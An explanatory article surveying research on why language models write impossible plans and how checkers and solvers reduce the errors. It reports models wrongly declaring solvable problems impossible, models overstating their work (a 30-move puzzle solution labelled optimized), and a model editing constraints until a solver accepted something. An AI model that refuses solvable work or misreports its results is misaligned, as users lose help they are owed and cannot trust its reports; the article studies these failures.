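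A newer study, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026), tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all older models that don't reason at length. It made delivery problems unsolvable by removing the only truck in the destination city, and made similar small changes to hospital and computing problems. Across nine ways of prompting the models or running them as agents, they recognized 32 of 360 unsolvable cases. When they wrote a complete plan in advance, 13 of their 22 correct refusals were for the same problem, in which a robot could never pick up a ball. The models almost never refused a solvable problem.

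*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tests stronger models on 329 mathematical problems, such as arranging golfers into groups so that no two meet twice. Of these problems, 101 have no solution. GPT-5.5 scored highest without tools, at 66.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running without extended thinking, scored 18.5%, less than the 30.7% it would have got by calling every problem impossible.

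Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized only 17 of the 101 unsolvable problems. It correctly judged at least 220 of the 228 solvable problems to be solvable, but gave faulty solutions to most of the solvable problems. Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged whether a solution existed on about 142 problems. Since only 101 problems were unsolvable, it must have wrongly refused, or failed to answer, at least 41 solvable ones.

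| Model and test | Unsolvable problems recognized | Solvable problems wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, block stacking (2024) | 27% | 0% |
| o1-preview, disguised block stacking (2024) | 16% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions, planning (2026) | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, *MathConstraint* (2026) | 16.8% | at most 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *MathConstraint* (2026) | not reported | at least 18%, including missing answers |

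These problems were unusually hard because Pati and colleagues kept only those that at least one leading model had failed. The conflict in a ward manager's request would often be much more obvious. When GPT-5.5 could run code, including solvers, it correctly judged whether a solution existed on 94.2% of the problems, up from 79.0% without these tools.

Models can also do well when the conflict is simple and the prompt mentions the possibility, as with *TREK*'s impossible trips. Lin and colleagues gave models contradictory positions for places on a map and let them answer "inconsistent". o4-mini gave that answer in 98.95% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and GPT-4o in 15%. Lin and colleagues do not report how often models answered "inconsistent" for consistent maps, so a general tendency to give that answer could explain part of o4-mini's score.

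### Refusing requests that have a solution

Giving a model the option to say no can make it refuse too often. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b on problems of pairing people or exchanging goods according to their preferences.

Suppose a hospital has to pair two new nurses with two mentors. One strict rule in the study forbids any pairing in which a nurse and a mentor who are not paired would both be at least as happy with each other as with their assigned partners. If nobody has a preference, every pairing breaks this rule, because any nurse and mentor who are not paired would be just as happy together. With other preferences, a valid pairing may exist, and a standard procedure can find one or show that there is none.

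When the prompt allowed models to report that no solution existed, they recognized more of the impossible cases but also declared more of the solvable ones impossible. When the researchers instead supplied four or five finished pairings and a "none of the above" option, models never chose that option if one of the pairings was valid, but they also chose it too rarely if none was.

The difference probably comes from how much searching each task requires. A model that has to build a pairing may answer that none exists because it failed to find one. A model that picks from a short list doesn't have to search, but it can easily choose a pairing that satisfies only a weaker version of the rule. Nearly all the wrong choices were of that kind.

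"I could not find a plan" and "no plan exists" are different answers, and only the second needs a proof. The first would often be more honest, but models do not readily give it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that many models kept trying to solve problems beyond their ability even when told they could decline, although Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 did respond to the instruction.

False claims that a problem is impossible can also be harder to correct than bad plans. Hosseini and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b what was wrong with a proposed solution and let them try again. This helped with exchanges of goods, where the models usually proposed a solution, but barely helped with pairings, where they tended to declare the problem impossible at once and so gave no solution to correct.

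### What a useful refusal contains

A correct refusal may still leave the user unsure how to proceed. *Soohak* (2026), a collection of advanced mathematics questions, includes some with flawed or missing assumptions. For these questions, a model gets credit only if it explains that the question has no definite answer as written. A refusal that doesn't address the mathematics is marked wrong.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a planning assistant that can explain why a task is unsolvable by listing sets of goals that conflict. It can also list sets of goals that the user could give up to make the task solvable. For the ward, four requirements conflict: someone works the day shift, someone works the night shift, Ana has Tuesday off, and nobody works both shifts. Dropping any one of them makes a roster possible, so the manager could ask Ana to take a different day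 off.

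## Why the errors persist

A model may produce an impossible plan because it loses track of what its own steps have changed, carries an early mistake forward, solves a familiar version of the problem instead of the one given, or misses an unstated condition. Its training may also have rewarded attempting a task more than refusing it. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much more thoroughly than others.

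### What a model can track in one pass

Most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer combines information from all the text so far in parallel, so producing one token takes the same number of successive stages whether the request has ten lines or ten thousand. This is a handicap when each step of a problem depends on the result of the one before, such as tracking which of five cups hides a coin while someone keeps swapping them.

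Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the limit in terms of circuits. If a transformer reads n tokens and stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision, a circuit of fixed depth can decide anything the transformer can decide in one pass. The circuit uses AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with n. The problems that such circuits can solve make up the class TC⁰.

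If a standard conjecture is true, the shell game lies outside TC⁰, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) concludes that a fixed-depth transformer therefore cannot play it correctly for every number of swaps. The conjecture is unproved. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, including the shell game.

The limit applies only as the number of steps grows without bound. It doesn't stop a model from getting a four-line care plan right.

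Written reasoning relaxes the limit, because each token that a model writes becomes part of its input for the next. After writing "the coin is under cup 4", the model has to work out only the next swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a chain of thought only slightly extends the problems a transformer can solve if its length grows with the logarithm of the input, but extends them substantially if it grows in proportion to the input. For a thousand swaps, those lengths are roughly ten notes and a thousand notes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) includes a proof that the longer kind is enough for the five-cup game. These proofs show that suitable settings of a transformer exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

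### Which kinds of tracking fail

Plans don't all need tracking as hard as the shell game. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four levels of difficulty, shown here with invented examples:

| Kind of update | Example from a plan |
|---|---|
| A value that never changes | The clinic is on Park Street |
| A new value replaces the old one | Put the insulin pen in the travel bag |
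| A value changes relative to itself | Move the visit 20 minutes later |
| Two values change places | Ana and Ben swap shifts |

A reader can find the pen using only the last line that moved it, but finding out who works on Tuesday after a long series of swaps requires following the swaps in order.

The researchers trained small models on sequences of up to 256 updates. Transformers learned the two easier kinds at those lengths but became unreliable on longer sequences, and they never fully learned swaps. Recurrent models, which carry a running state from one token to the next, handled the first three kinds perfectly on sequences of up to 64,000 updates. The transformer design therefore seems to be part of the problem.

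The same study tested four leading models from autumn 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All did well on the two easier kinds of problem. On the two harder kinds, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These reasoning models can write down intermediate states, so the one-pass limit alone cannot explain the failure. Failures at such lengths also cannot explain why a model misplaces an insulin pen, which is a short problem of an easier kind.

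Tang and colleagues found a weakness in older models that affects even short texts. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the locations of objects from CodeLlama-13B's internal activity just before it listed the contents of a box. Probes that predicted whether an object mentioned in the text was in that box were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that predicted which of all the boxes held an object were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing.

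The model apparently kept no running record of the boxes and gathered the relevant lines only when the question named a box. Probes this simple can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the result fits the mistake described earlier, in which removing a pill from one box also erased it from another.

### How much writing helps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of written reasoning on a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words, each paired with a number, then looks up one word after another and keeps a running total. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

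But writing notes while reasoning helps only if a model can connect each note to a place in the text. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. The median measurement stayed mostly exact up to 50 items, and the best up to 627. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens and left the median count unchanged. Reasoning did improve the tracking of named objects severalfold. A note such as "the pen is in the fridge" stays useful because the pen has a name, whereas "37 so far" doesn't identify which "a" was the 37th. Rosters have names and dates, so this limit may rarely matter for them.

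Models also make errors in the steps they write out. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to solve resource puzzles by writing out a search. Many steps in the search either record a new state or recognize one already reached. These made up 57% of all steps but 92% of the first errors, mostly because the model mistook one type for the other.

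The error rate on such lines was only about 0.3%, yet 22% of the 24,000 attempts contained an error somewhere. The researchers restarted 767 attempts that contained such an error from the point just before it. The models then succeeded 16.5% of the time without help, 45.4% when given the correct line, and 44.5% when told only whether the state was new. So in many of these cases, the model could have solved the rest of the puzzle if it had not lost track once.

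### Early commitment

A model that writes from left to right cannot go back and change a line. If a care plan opens with the clinic appointment at 9:50, the rest of the plan must either fit that time or contradict it. The model can correct itself further down, or try out the times in its reasoning before it writes the plan, but it often does neither.

Sinha and colleagues tested how earlier mistakes affect later steps by varying the share of wrong totals earlier in the conversation. They counted a new step as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at the 100th turn still fell as the share of earlier errors rose, so old mistakes made new ones more likely in addition to being carried forward. Larger models were no more resistant, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

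That result suggests that reasoning can overcome early commitment, but a mistake within the reasoning can be just as hard to recover from. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, deleted the sentences that announced the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. They then gave the altered text to a small reasoning model as if it were the model's own first step, and let the model continue.

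| Model | Correct first step | Altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The altered step was an unusually persuasive mistake because it was an almost complete solution with a wrong number in it. Liao and colleagues ran a broader test in which they gave eight open models faulty first steps, and found that performance fell by at most 11.4%. The size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the kind of mistake.

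*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined when a model starts to favor a wrong answer, using image-based multiple-choice questions that the model had answered incorrectly. Before any reasoning, the correct option was slightly ahead on average, with a score of 0.285 against 0.268 for the option the model eventually chose. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led, and it stayed ahead to the end. Because the study selected questions with wrong answers, the wrong option had to take the lead at some point, but the scores show how early this happened.

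Models don't always keep what they settled first. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* also reports how 15 models handled incompatible instructions. When two instructions conflicted, models tended to follow the one that took more planning, such as solving an ordering puzzle, and break the simpler one, such as avoiding the letter "r". The paper compares this to the sunk-cost effect, in which people stick with something because of the effort they have already put into it. With many conflicting instructions, however, models dropped the hardest ones first.

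Early commitment better explains why a mistake persists than why it occurred. Models can also revise their plans when asked, as when a checklist helped GPT-5.4 correct its kitchen plans.

### Familiar wording

A language model might solve a planning problem partly by recognizing it. Training text contains many puzzles about stacking blocks and delivering parcels, and words such as "truck" and "load" suggest what usually comes next. If the model relies on such cues, disguising the words should make it perform worse but should not affect a conventional planner, which doesn't use their meaning.

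Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tried this on 360 newly generated tasks from eight families of puzzles. Some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all objects, properties and actions. The study first appeared in November 2025, and a 2026 revision added newer models. The table shows the number of tasks solved:

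| Solver | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched the planner LAMA on the ordinary tasks but solved about a quarter fewer when the names were replaced with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer, so dependence on familiar names seems to be shrinking. Part of each drop may instead come from the difficulty of copying random strings accurately over hundreds of steps.

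Recognizing disguised tasks doesn't seem to have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro much. Its reasoning showed that it regularly identified four of the eight task families from their structure, including a puzzle about pushing boxes. With the disguise, it solved 7 fewer tasks in those four families (97 instead of 104) and also 7 fewer in the other four (134 instead of 141).

Changing the problem itself can lower accuracy more than changing the names. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (first published October 2025), Huang, Mohan and colleagues added one sentence, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after," to well-known puzzles. This often halved the share of correct plans. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the study, the share dropped by around 30%. Some plans broke the new constraint or the original rules, and models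 also produced plans for puzzles that the added sentence had made unsolvable.

Some of the drop in performance on puzzles with added constraints must have come from models misunderstanding or mistranslating the constraints. Constraints can also make a puzzle harder as well as less familiar, for instance by requiring a longer plan. But the added difficulty can't explain the whole drop, because performance also fell when models only translated the puzzle into a formal language and left the search to a solver, which has little trouble with a longer search.

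GPT-5.5 did worse when the same project constraints were reordered and reworded, which also suggests that familiarity matters. Agents tend to estimate their working time as if a human were doing the work, and this may be another example. But familiarity cannot explain why models fail at standard tasks in standard wording.

### Conditions that nobody states

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away, and most recommended walking. The only sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

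A plan based on that advice would be impossible in the same way as the care plan. The washing step requires the car to be at the car wash, and no step takes it there. People don't mention this condition because everyone knows it. The models could presumably output this condition if asked directly, but their advice presumably follows the more usual pattern, in which a short distance is a reason to walk.

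BrainBench, published in March 2026, gives a broader measure of how common these errors are than a single question can. It has 100 questions in 20 categories, including one about whether to walk or sail to a dock to have a boat repaired. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of the eight models tested, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The average was 80% on questions about keeping track of states and identities, but 40% on questions that depend on unstated physical conditions, where GPT-4o got none right. The benchmark wasn't given to people, so the claim that anyone could answer its questions easily is untested.

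Extended thinking added only about 3 points overall. GPT-5.4 improved by 20 points or more in some categories but got 26.7 points worse on questions about everyday physics. Each category has only five questions, so a few answers can produce large swings. The paper describes ten runs of each question, but its total of 300 responses per model implies three. With three runs, a drop of 26.7 points is four answers out of 15.

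Unstated conditions help explain why some itineraries ignore a disabled traveller's needs and some kitchen plans omit precautions that most recipes don't mention. They do not explain the many failures in which the prompt spelled out the constraint. In kitchen tasks, for example, models kept picking up a second object even though the prompt stated that they could hold only one.

### Rewards for a complete-looking answer

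Grading could also encourage impossible plans. Suppose that a grader gives 1 point for a correct plan and 0 for anything else, and that a model's plan has a probability q of being correct. An attempt then earns q points on average and a refusal earns nothing, so it pays to attempt even a hopeless task. If a wrong plan costs c points, an attempt earns

q − c(1 − q)

which is positive only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 4 points, a model should decline unless it is more than 80% likely to be right. Training with the first kind of grading would favour models that always produce a plan.

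One hypothesis is that models produce impossible plans because the raters and automatic graders used in training prefer a complete plan to a correct refusal, but the evidence for it is indirect. In their survey, Song and colleagues attribute some reasoning failures to training on next-token prediction, which favours likely continuations over deliberate reasoning. They add that training on people's ratings can amplify biases that the raters share. Neither point shows that raters or graders have this preference.

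Some behaviour fits the hypothesis. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a forum post about models from early 2025, describes a sliding-tile puzzle for which GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution, labelled "carefully reasoned and optimized". An online solver found one with 15 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified a question as faulty but still chose the closest option, which also looks like the result of learning to finish a task no matter what.

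Other explanations fit these cases equally well. Ruling out every plan is harder than writing one, and many prompts require an answer in a fixed format. A simple preference for complete answers also would not explain Claude Opus 4.7's many missing answers and wrong refusals in *MathConstraint*. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, reward only one of them for correct refusals, and compare how they handle requests that have no solution.

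### Systematic and random errors

These explanations predict different patterns when a model repeats a task. A habit, such as recommending a walk for any short distance, should produce the same mistake nearly every time. A slip in tracking might occur in one run and not in the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separate the two using a standard formula:

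error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. The researchers call the random share of the error its incoherence:

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose that the correct start for the clinic appointment is 10:05 and a model plans the morning many times. Measured in minutes, the errors would be:

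| Start times across the runs | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9:50 | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 9:50, half 10:05 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 0.5 |
| Half 9:50, half 10:20 | 0 | 225 | 1 |

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all available by summer 2025, on tasks such as science questions and software repairs. In all the models and tasks, errors were more incoherent the longer the model reasoned or acted. Incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can rise while the total falls. The finding therefore doesn't mean that longer reasoning makes answers worse.

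It is also unclear whether longer reasoning causes incoherence. Incoherence rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same problem, but deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced it slightly. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom, because a model that is no longer making progress keeps reasoning.

Larger models made fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors were not consistently more systematic. Incoherence fell with size on easy tasks but stayed the same or rose on hard ones. In small transformers trained to carry out a step-by-step mathematical procedure, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so the models got better at aiming for the right result sooner than they became reliable at reaching it.

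A single explanation is unlikely to cover both the errors that models make every time and those they make only sometimes. Both patterns appear in BrainBench, a related test that has no scheduling tasks. All eight models got three of its questions wrong in every run, which suggests a shared habit. On the other questions, the same model was often right in one run and wrong in another.

### Basic limits or shrinking ones

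Some people see these failures as signs of a basic limit. The forum post about GPT-4.5's puzzle gives an example from a story written with Claude. A character leaves a jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket, then later in the scene touches the item in her pocket. The writer argues that such a simple mistake, after so much training, shows an inability to generalize beyond familiar patterns, but does not claim that language models could never learn to handle this case.

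The post also predicts that companies will fix these particular failures, and argues that the fixes would not count against its view. That is reasonable if the fixes come from training on the same examples, but it makes the view hard to test. Anyone who holds it has to explain results on new problems. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks for their study, and the number solved rose from none for GPT-3.5 to 205 for GPT-5 and 245 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also retained 95% of its successes in the disguised task families that it did not recognize.

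The opposing view is that errors become rarer as models improve, and that small gains have large effects on long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, Sinha and colleagues give the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s as

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model has the same chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, raising that chance from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of plan it can complete half the time from about 69 steps to about 693. On a test of single-step tasks, the same improvement would raise the score by less than one percentage point.

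If this view is right, the uneven progress still needs explaining. Dai and Fan found that the median number of identical items that models could count rose only 1.6-fold across successive years of release, while the median amount of text they could accept grew about 80-fold. The accuracy of leading models from autumn 2026 still fell to chance level on long series of swaps. The formula also simplifies by assuming a steady success rate, since errors can make further errors more likely.

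The two views conflict less than they seem to. A transformer's design may fix what it can do in one pass, while it can handle longer plans as it writes out more of its working and makes fewer mistakes. For a plan covering one morning, the evidence favours the view that the errors are shrinking. Large schedules leave much less room for error. If a model met each of 740 hard constraints 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, more than half of its schedules would break at least one and be unusable.

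## What reduces the errors

Most remedies leave less of the planning to the language model. In the mildest, the model is prompted to review its own work. Stronger remedies add a program that checks the plan, a solver that finds it, or tools that supply the facts it depends on.

### Asking the model to review its own plan

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes early experiments in which GPT-4's answers got worse after it criticized and revised them. The task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. GPT-4 often failed to recognize a correct colouring, kept revising and ended with a wrong one.

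Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got large gains by asking for a more specific review. They prompted the model to take each action in turn, find its preconditions in the rules, check that they held, and write out the resulting state. If the model rejected the plan, it tried again with the failed plan and the review in its prompt, up to ten times. The table shows the share of correct plans from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The last column shows the results when a checking program replaced the model's own review.

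| Puzzle | First plan | After self-review | With a checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Stacking 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Harder deliveries | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

The gain depended on the review instructions. In a separate test on 1,000 block-stacking problems, about 56% of first plans were correct, and the full review prompt raised this to 79.5%. Removing the puzzle's rules from the prompt lowered the result to 74.4%, and also removing the three steps for checking an action lowered it to 64.0%. A prompt that just told the model to verify the plan by reasoning about it raised accuracy to only 57.5%.

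Most of the remaining mistakes were wrong plans that the model approved. Suppose that a plan is right with probability p, and that a review approves right plans with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If each attempt is independent, the share of approved plans that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, this is 91% when the model is right half the time, but only 34% when it is right 5% of the time. The same reviewer is therefore much less useful on problems the model can rarely solve.

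Self-review can also add errors. In the simulated kitchen, it helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but increased the failures of three other models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tried a method called Self-Refine on older models. It used about five times as many tokens as a single answer, never raised the success rate by more than five percentage points, and lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 12.5% to 7.5%. But the reviews in that study checked only for wrong names and formatting, so it did not test whether a model can find an impossible step.

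The same researchers had a second copy of the model review each action before an agent carried it out. The agent with a reviewer never did better than the ordinary agent, and 15.0% of its runs on solvable tasks reached the limit on calls, compared with 0.6% without the reviewer. The reviewer saw only what the agent had seen. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) suggests that a model judges its own output worse than an independent observer does, even when the model has outside evidence.

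### Letting a checker send the plan back

A model can write a plan and have a separate program check it, instead of judging the plan itself. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) found that about 12% of GPT-4's plans were correct. Sending the model error reports from VAL, a plan-checking program, improved its plans.

Kambhampati and colleagues turned this into a general design, LLM-Modulo, in 2024. The model proposes a plan, several checkers list what is wrong with it, and the model revises it. The model can also convert plans into a format that the checkers can process, or help people write down the rules. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied the design to travel planning. Its system combined the errors from all the checkers into one prompt and stopped when the itinerary passed every check or after ten rounds.

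If the checkers are correct, an accepted plan breaks none of the constraints they cover. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that whether the loop finds a plan at all still depends on the model. If each proposal has an independent 20% chance of being feasible, ten rounds find a feasible plan 89% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they find one less than 10% of the time. Useful feedback should raise the chance with each round, but even with a checking program, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved only 38.8% of the harder delivery problems. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), precise feedback sometimes fixed a workflow that was nearly right but did not reliably do more.

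### Translating the request for a solver

A solver also does the search, so the model only has to state the problem. Suppose someone writes: "Plastering the hall takes two days and painting it takes one. Let the plaster dry for a day before painting, and finish as soon as possible." Let s₁ and s₂ be the days on which plastering and painting start, counting from 0.

| Wording | Translation |
|---|---|
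| Plastering takes two days | plastering ends at s₁ + 2 |
| Painting takes one | painting ends at s₂ + 1 |
| Let the plaster dry for a day before painting | s₂ ≥ s₁ + 2 + 1 |
| Finish as soon as possible | make s₂ + 1 as small as possible |

Work cannot begin before day 0, so s₁ ≥ 0. The solver returns s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 3, and the work takes four days in total.

Models often make mistakes when they write this kind of translation as ordinary solver code, as *SCHEDBench*'s code test showed. In August 2026, the two researchers behind that test proposed a simpler target. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* introduces SDDL, a scheduling language with only seven kinds of statement. The plastering job needs three of them:

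```
task("plaster", duration=2)
task("dry", duration=1)
task("paint", duration=1)
before("plaster", "dry")
before("dry", "paint")
penalize("makespan", weight=1)
```

Drying is a separate task because "before" cannot specify how long to wait. A fixed program turns these statements into solver code, so the model never has to define variables or choose solver commands.

The researchers tested SDDL on 300 *SCHEDBench* problems, 100 of each type. These are the feasibility rates for Qwen3.5-27B:

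| Type of problem | Schedule written directly | Ordinary solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop | 52% | 53% | 96% |
| Multi-mode projects | 15% | 5% | 53% |
| Single-mode projects | 4% | 7% | 17% |
| All | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |

Devstral Small 2, another small model, scored 1.3% when it wrote schedules directly, 7.0% with solver code and 28.3% with SDDL. With SDDL, Qwen3.5-27B nearly matched much stronger models on the same problems. GPT-5.5 scored 57.0% when it wrote schedules directly, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with solver code, up from 4.7% without it.

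The schedules were also closer to the best known solutions. For Qwen3.5-27B's job-shop schedules, the median gap was 697% when the model wrote them directly and zero with SDDL. The study did not test SDDL on the strongest models, and it did not include nurse rosters.

### A valid answer to the wrong problem

If the model leaves out the drying day, the constraint becomes s₂ ≥ s₁ + 2. The solver then schedules the painting for day 2, while the plaster is still wet. It raises no error and correctly reports that no shorter schedule meets the constraints it was given.

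Omissions like this were the most common fault in the SDDL study, which examined 40 failures from four small models and identified the cause of 36. In 19, every task was present but some of the links that put tasks in order were missing or garbled. One translation had all 32 tasks, all four resources and every duration right, but lacked two "before" statements.

Stronger models make translation errors too. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) had three models write solver programs for 100 kinds of problem and ran the programs on 4,577 examples. When the programs used a standard solver through Python, 10.7% of the answers from GPT-5.3-Codex's programs and 12.2% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed verification. Some of these answers may have been feasible, because suboptimal answers counted as failures on problems that asked for the best solution.

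Asking for faster programs barely helped and sometimes made results worse. The median speed-up was between 3% and 12%, while the share of examples that DeepSeek-V3.2's programs solved correctly fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. Models sometimes added unverified limits, which can rule out the right answer.

In *OR-License* (2026), a test on realistic optimization projects, mistakes in coding and delivery were the largest category of error for only two of 11 models. Wrongly stated constraints were the largest category for Claude Opus 5, at 42.7% of its errors. *COOPA* (2026) cites an analysis in which incomplete translations caused 56.3% of a sample of modelling errors.

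A solver's error messages reveal few of these mistakes. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, estimates that such messages address only the 21% to 31% of failures that are pure coding errors. It also describes a test called ReLoop, which changes a number in a constraint and checks whether the answer changes. If the drying time rises from one day to five and the finish date stays the same, the program probably omits the drying time.

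ReLoop increased the share of correct translations from 22.6% to 31.1% for a Claude Opus model, but most were still wrong. It can also raise false alarms, because a constraint may be present without affecting the result. For example, if wiring the house takes three weeks, a few more days of drying would not delay the finish.

Other checks on translations make mistakes of their own. *ORSMT* (2026) describes a checker that rejected a certified answer of 34 because of a supposedly better alternative whose listed costs added up to 37.

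### When the solver finds no solution

When a solver reports that no solution exists, the request may be impossible, or the language model may have added a constraint that nobody asked for. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) helps the model tell these cases apart by sending it a minimal set of conflicting constraints.

The program finds this set by removing one constraint at a time. If the others still conflict, it leaves that constraint out; otherwise, it puts it back. For example, if Ana and Ben's ward adds a rule that Ben has Friday off to its four conflicting requirements for Tuesday, the program discards the Friday rule because the other four still conflict without it. It keeps those four because removing any one of them ends the conflict. The model then has four constraints to compare with the request, rather than only a report of failure.

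Sarkar tested the effect of giving models the set of conflicting constraints, using 77 problems, 14 of them impossible. DeepSeek-V3.2, the weaker of the two models tested, invented solutions to 79% of the impossible problems when it received only the solver's message, because it kept editing the constraints until something worked. When it received the set of conflicting constraints, it invented a solution to one impossible problem (7%).

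The stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, gained little from revision. It handled 84.4% of the problems correctly without revision, 88.3% with the solver's messages alone, and 89.6% with the conflicting sets. All 12 of its initial failures were on staff scheduling, where it had to count workers across shifts, and revision fixed only four. When it reasoned in writing without a solver, it handled 98.7% of all the problems correctly, including every scheduling problem. For problems this small, a solver's main advantage is that it can prove that an answer is the best one or that no answer exists.

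### Planning trips and medicines with search

Some systems use the language model for only part of the planning. *ROAM* (Ye and Lin, November 2026) describes an itinerary planner for four Chinese cities in which the language model interprets the traveller's request at the start and writes up the finished schedule. In between, the program picks matching places from a database of 510, groups nearby ones into days and looks for a short route through each day. If a visit would begin after closing time, the program tries swapping it with later visits and drops it if no swap works.

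Three-day plans from *ROAM* averaged 27.5 places, compared with 19.3 when the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote the plan alone. When Ye and Lin switched off the opening-hours repair, about 30% of visits began after closing time. ROAM's routes were 3.1 times shorter per stop than those of a system that only looked up places, but slightly longer than the model's alone (677 metres per stop compared with 633, with cycling and driving distances scaled down).

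More places do not make a plan more feasible. Ye and Lin do not report how many of the model's own itineraries conflicted with opening hours, so the benefit over an ordinary chatbot is unclear. *ROAM*'s formal definition of feasibility requires only that the traveller arrive before closing time, even if they cannot finish the visit. Its sunny-day plan for Shanghai has 33 places in three days, so at the default of an hour each, visits would fill 11 hours of a 12-hour day. The test ran each of 36 requests once and ignored live traffic, queues and ticket availability.

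In medication planning, the model can stay out of the plan altogether. Vernik, Tuisov and colleagues, in *Personalized Medication Planning via Direct Domain Modeling and LLM-Generated Heuristics*, presented a system in 2026 that chooses drugs, doses and times for a simulated patient. Every required effect must reach its target, every measurement must stay within safe limits, and all the drugs must eventually leave the body. The system calculates a drug's effect from its concentration C in an organ:

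effect = E_max × C / (C + EC₅₀)

E_max is the largest effect the drug can have, and EC₅₀ is the concentration that gives half that effect. The researchers wrote this drug model and its safety checks by hand. A search program tries sequences of doses and discards any that break a limit. The language model writes only a heuristic, a piece of code that estimates how far a sequence is from the goal, so the search can try promising sequences first. A bad heuristic can slow the search but cannot get an unsafe plan past the checks.

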